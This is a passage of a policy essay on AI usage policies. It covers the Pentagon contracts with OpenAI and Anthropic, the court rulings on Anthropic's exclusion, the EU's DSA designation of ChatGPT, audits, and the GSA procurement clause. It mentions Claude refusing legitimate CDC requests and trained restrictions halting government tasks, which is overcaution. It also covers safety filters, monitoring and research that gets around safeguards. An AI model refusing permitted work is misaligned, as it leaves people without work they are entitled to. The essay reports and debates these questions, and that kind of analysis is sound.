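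OpenAI responds to such objections by saying that its technical controls provide most of the protection. The Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI says it runs the software that screens requests, can update that software, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman accepts that this "safety stack" may be the most meaningful protection available, because it could block a prohibited use before it happened. Anthropic had less protection. The monitoring software on its military model recorded risk scores that the company could not read, and it could not intervene.

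A contract for any lawful use and a filter that blocks some lawful uses will eventually conflict, and the published terms do not settle which prevails. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the contract to prevail. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that the quality of OpenAI's models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which would mean that the filter protects the public only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it.

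### What the released contracts show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. In the original agreements, all four companies promised not only to sell software but also to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on future models and take part in simulated exercises. The Pentagon could in turn brief them on its missions and on threats. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings".

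That amendment also has a section on "System Oversight" that might show how far OpenAI's controls reach, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

The most disputed passage concerns how often a model may refuse an order. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract under which OpenAI would supply national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI says the text was an earlier Pentagon draft whose wording it rejected. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase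 appears in no active contract with the company.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed it was the signed version, retracted that within hours and later said it was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The February amendment has a section under the same heading, but it is entirely redacted. Until the government releases that text, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account, although the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

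A model with a low refusal rate can still have safeguards, though Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, takes the phrase to mean a model without them. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Khlaaf also objects to companies deciding what a state may do in war, whatever the terms of the final contract, a position closer to Hegseth's than to Anthropic's.

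### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue in two places because one of the two statutes sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The first final judgment came on 27 August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

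A hearing might have corrected the memo's claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted this, since it had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed working with the company on a newer model, Mythos. The statute also required a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

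Lin's judgment protected the company from punishment, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the two restrictions themselves had no protection. A developer can therefore win in court on every important point and still have no right to put its usage policy into a government contract.

The second court disagreed with the first and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity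 to respond. He also rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not on its opinions about AI regulation.

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave these verbs neutral dictionary meanings, so Anthropic's motive did not matter. CCIA thinks this reading turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. On free speech, however, the two courts judged the same events and reached opposite conclusions.

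The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, but it is hard to limit to Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. A model from a supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" may also refuse an order or make a mistake.

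Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right about what the ruling means, it is awkward for OpenAI's safety stack, because a supplier whose controls work is more exposed to exclusion than one whose limits exist only in writing.

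Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin erred. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

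On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion stands under one statute, and Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans.

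### The price of refusing

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence against the claim that developers always give in. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. The true loss is uncertain and may still grow. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

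A weaker version of the criticism about commercial pressure still holds. Anthropic had already given the military looser terms than the public, and it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Its refusal to drop the rest did not keep AI out of the work it objected to, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. Public pressure pushed OpenAI to tighten its surveillance clause within days, so customers and employees have some influence when they are paying attention. But OpenAI's Sam Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

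## Who should set the limits: the case for law and outside oversight

When one developer keeps a restriction and its rivals drop it, a determined customer can switch to one of them. A law can bind every developer, or bind the customer. Some critics of acceptable use policies would want legislation even if developers kept all their promises, because they object to private companies making such important rules.

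### The argument from legitimacy

Acceptable use policies affect many people who never agreed to them, such as the mother in the voice-cloning scam. Those people cannot vote on the rules or appeal a company's decision. Rules that affect the public this much should come from people who answer to the public, so legislators should write them, or at least set their limits.

Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*. They begin with the writer Cory Doctorow's remark that someone always makes the rules, either accountable officials in public or executives who answer to shareholders in private. They also draw on older work about social media. The legal scholar Przemyslaw Palka called the terms of online platforms "terms of injustice" and argued that society should stop tolerating them. Edwards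 and colleagues think this is unlikely. They take a more modest point from Nicolas Suzor, another scholar of platforms, that published terms help outsiders see where a company falls short of consumer law and due process.

The claim that these rules affect the public is easy to defend, but it is a little too strong to say that the public has no influence over them. A backlash from users and employees led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon deal within days. Competition may also give users some power, though Edwards and colleagues found much the same terms at 13 services of different sizes and from different countries, and people who aren't customers can't switch to a competitor.

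The conclusion is harder to defend, because many private decisions affect the public without giving it a right to make them. A newspaper can refuse an advertisement, and a chemicals supplier can turn away a buyer it distrusts. Firms may generally choose what they sell, and a developer that won't serve political campaigns is using the same freedom. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a legal minimum that no developer can abandon when a large customer objects, but it gives much less support to a law that would stop developers from setting stricter limits.

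Defenders of private rules also point out that legislation is slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's strictest rules for online services will not apply to it until January 2027. Private rules filled part of that gap, but they can also delay legislation. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* (2026) summarises Newman and Sawicki's argument that courts need the opportunity to set precedents, which influence legislation. Courts lose that opportunity when terms keep disputes away from them.

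A law can also be less restrictive than the policy it replaces. Several startups in Klyman's survey banned the use of their models for political campaigning, but American legislators could hardly do the same, because the First Amendment protects campaigning. A government that decides which uses are forbidden may ban the use of models to criticize it.

### The government's version

Supporters of the Pentagon start from the same premise about accountability. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He says decisions about war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". The institute also told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates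 a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Supporters of legislation can agree with most of Thayer's argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. They disagree about what should happen where the law sets no specific limit. Thayer would leave the decision to the president and the officials who answer to him. Critics of "any lawful use" reply that Congress should decide, and that its silence doesn't amount to permission.

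In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the American military from using lethal autonomous weapons, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. The general laws of war still apply to such weapons. Beyond those, what counts as lawful depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

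### Disclosure and fair enforcement

The mildest legal remedy is to make companies disclose their rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the documentation they give to companies that build on the models and, on request, to regulators. It does not require the policies to prohibit anything in particular. These records could help a regulator establish what the rules were at a given time, but they don't have to cover enforcement.

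Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all online intermediaries to have clear terms, enforce them fairly and consider users' fundamental rights. According to an outline of the Act by EMR (2022), a German media law institute, the duty to give reasons in Article 17 covers only hosting services. Full appeal rights apply only to online platforms, a narrower group of hosts.

Edwards and colleagues concluded that AI models as such fall outside these rules, called the result unjust and proposed amending the Act. The European Commission has since brought one chatbot under the Act's strictest rules without an amendment. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that designation. The threshold is 45 million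 monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It will also have to give outside researchers the data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

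It is uncertain how far these duties will apply to ordinary conversations. The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, and many people use ChatGPT without it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which they think may include the chat function.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI must give reasons to a user whose account it closes, because the DSA does not state whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is, since search engines store queries to personalise their results. ChatGPT also stores users' prompts and the custom versions of the chatbot that they build. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, OpenAI has to give the user reasons. Otherwise, the user is entitled to clear rules but perhaps not to an explanation of how OpenAI applied them.

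The audits may matter more. Auditors must check compliance with the whole DSA chapter that contains Article 14, so an outsider should for the first time examine whether OpenAI applies its terms as the law requires. That would partly address the criticism that companies enforce their rules out of sight.

This kind of oversight is expensive and slow. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argues for the designation, cites estimates that compliance can cost a single large platform up to €260 million a year. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. The Commission enforces these rules itself, and it is a political body under pressure from Washington, which has imposed visa bans on EU officials involved in regulating technology. A company might therefore escape a penalty for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

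### Independent audits and protection for researchers

Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and cover a developer's safety framework, which is its published plan for handling severe risks, but not its acceptable use policy. A company could therefore pass its audit while closing users' accounts arbitrarily.

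Extending the model to usage policies would not be difficult in principle. An auditor could take a random sample of closed accounts, and another of accounts that software flagged but staff left open, and judge both against the published policy. The auditor could publish error rates without publishing anyone's conversations. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, these rates would have helped show whether OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was reasonable. The auditor would have to read some private chats, so the law would need to limit how many it read and what happened to them.

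Independent researchers often look for problems that auditors don't. Longpre and colleagues, whose work on researchers' access Klyman cites, have proposed a safe harbour in which developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to close their accounts for it. The second promise matters more in practice, because a company can close an account in minutes and rarely sues anyone. Legislators could make both promises compulsory. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher, since a criminal can also describe an attack as a test. Developers would reasonably want researchers to register in advance or to report what they find within a fixed time. The DSA's rules on data access don't protect this kind of testing, because a right to request data doesn't include permission to get around a model's safeguards.

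### Consumer law

Newman and Sawicki found revision clauses in nearly all the American terms they studied, and they want the law to void the most one-sided provisions. As Equitable Growth reports, they would also ban terms that weaken individual users in disputes and discourage companies from combining many terms that favour the provider. They would make AI companies, rather than users, legally responsible for outputs that infringe copyright, partly because large companies have the money and influence to take part in writing new copyright rules but little incentive to do so while their users carry the risk.

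These reforms would address the charge that companies rewrite contracts at will, and would reduce the burdens that the contracts place on users. They would do little for anyone else, because consumer law protects the person who accepted the terms. Bans on fraud or harassment mostly protect strangers, and requiring users' consent for every change could harm those strangers by delaying bans on new forms of abuse. A law could instead let a company forbid new uses at short notice, but require a user's consent before the company took away their right to sue.

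Small businesses might get no help, because they often accept the same terms as individuals do but don't count as consumers. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have regulated unfair terms that providers of general-purpose models impose on small firms and startups. Edwards and colleagues regret that the final text left this out.

### When the state writes the list

China has gone further than Western governments. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, prohibit several kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must act, for instance by suspending the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. It must also give the public a way to complain. Edwards and colleagues add that developers need the internet regulator's approval before they offer a service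 to the public, and must submit their terms with the application. By April 2024, 117 models were on the official register.

On paper, this system addresses several of the critics' objections. The main prohibitions are in a public document, companies have to enforce them, and an outside body sees the terms before users do. But the same rules force companies to suppress political speech, and the regulator does not answer to voters. Putting the state in charge therefore addresses the legitimacy argument only if the public can remove the people who write the rules.

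Edwards and colleagues nevertheless think approval before launch could help control abusive terms elsewhere. A democratic government could adopt the procedure without the censorship. Its regulator might require every developer to offer notice, reasons and an appeal, but let each company decide which lawful uses to forbid.

### Military use and the missing statute

Warren's letter shows how little Congress knew about the Pentagon's contracts by the summer of 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreements allow the Pentagon to use the companies' technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Warren had asked about safeguards in March. In the letter, she complained that Congress had still received no meaningful details and requested the full text of all eight agreements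 by 20 July. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance.

Warren also asked whether the Pentagon planned to change Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate, and Warren asked how the Pentagon decides.

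A statute could turn Anthropic's two limits into rules for the military itself. The Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers, and no company would have a veto, so the law would also answer Thayer's objection. The law's effect would depend heavily on its definitions. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. A ban on "surveillance" that covered only intercepting messages would let analysts run a model over all that data.

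Enforcement would still be difficult, because the military does this work in secret and the people it affects rarely find out. Congress would need regular reports on how the military uses AI, with a classified version for the relevant committees. The Pentagon could fairly object that a detailed statute is hard to change during a war, but Congress could address much of that concern by allowing exceptions that a named official must approve and report.

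### The civilian procurement clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, proposed overriding suppliers' usage policies. GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier would not have had to retrain the model, so refusals learned in training could have remained, but it would probably have had to remove any separate filter that enforced its usage policy.

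After industry objected strongly, GSA dropped the broad licence from its next draft, in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes of the particular contract and the features the supplier sells commercially.

GSA issued the final version of the clause in the autumn as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before it formally amends them. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It still overrides any conflicting supplier policies or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An acceptable use policy can therefore bind a civilian agency only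 where it doesn't contradict the clause.

The government also obtained a protection that ordinary users lack. A supplier must notify the government within seven days of any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or increases its bias.

Other parts of the clause support the worry about censorship. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She feared officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produce content they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than earlier drafts, but said an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

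### What could reach open weights

Most of these measures depend on a company that provides a service. The DSA could apply to a firm that runs an open model as a public chatbot, but not to someone who runs the same model at home. China's measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not restrict a person abroad who downloads a Chinese model. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Consumer reforms might weaken open licences further by giving users more grounds to challenge the terms.

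Laws that regulate conduct still apply when someone uses an open-weight model, because fraud is illegal whichever model the fraudster used. A statute on military AI would likewise bind the armed forces even if they had downloaded the model and signed nothing. Procurement rules can also help, because they bind the contractor who supplies the system. GSA's clause covers open-weight models, and Will notes that GSA's exemption from passing on foreign-control requirements applies to models with public code and data but not to open-weight models.

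None of these laws would stop a criminal who expects to escape detection. The last reliable chance to limit what such a person can do is before the developer publishes the weights. If a developer weakens a model's dangerous skills at that stage, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a law could require independent testers to check the result, including by trying to train the skills back in.
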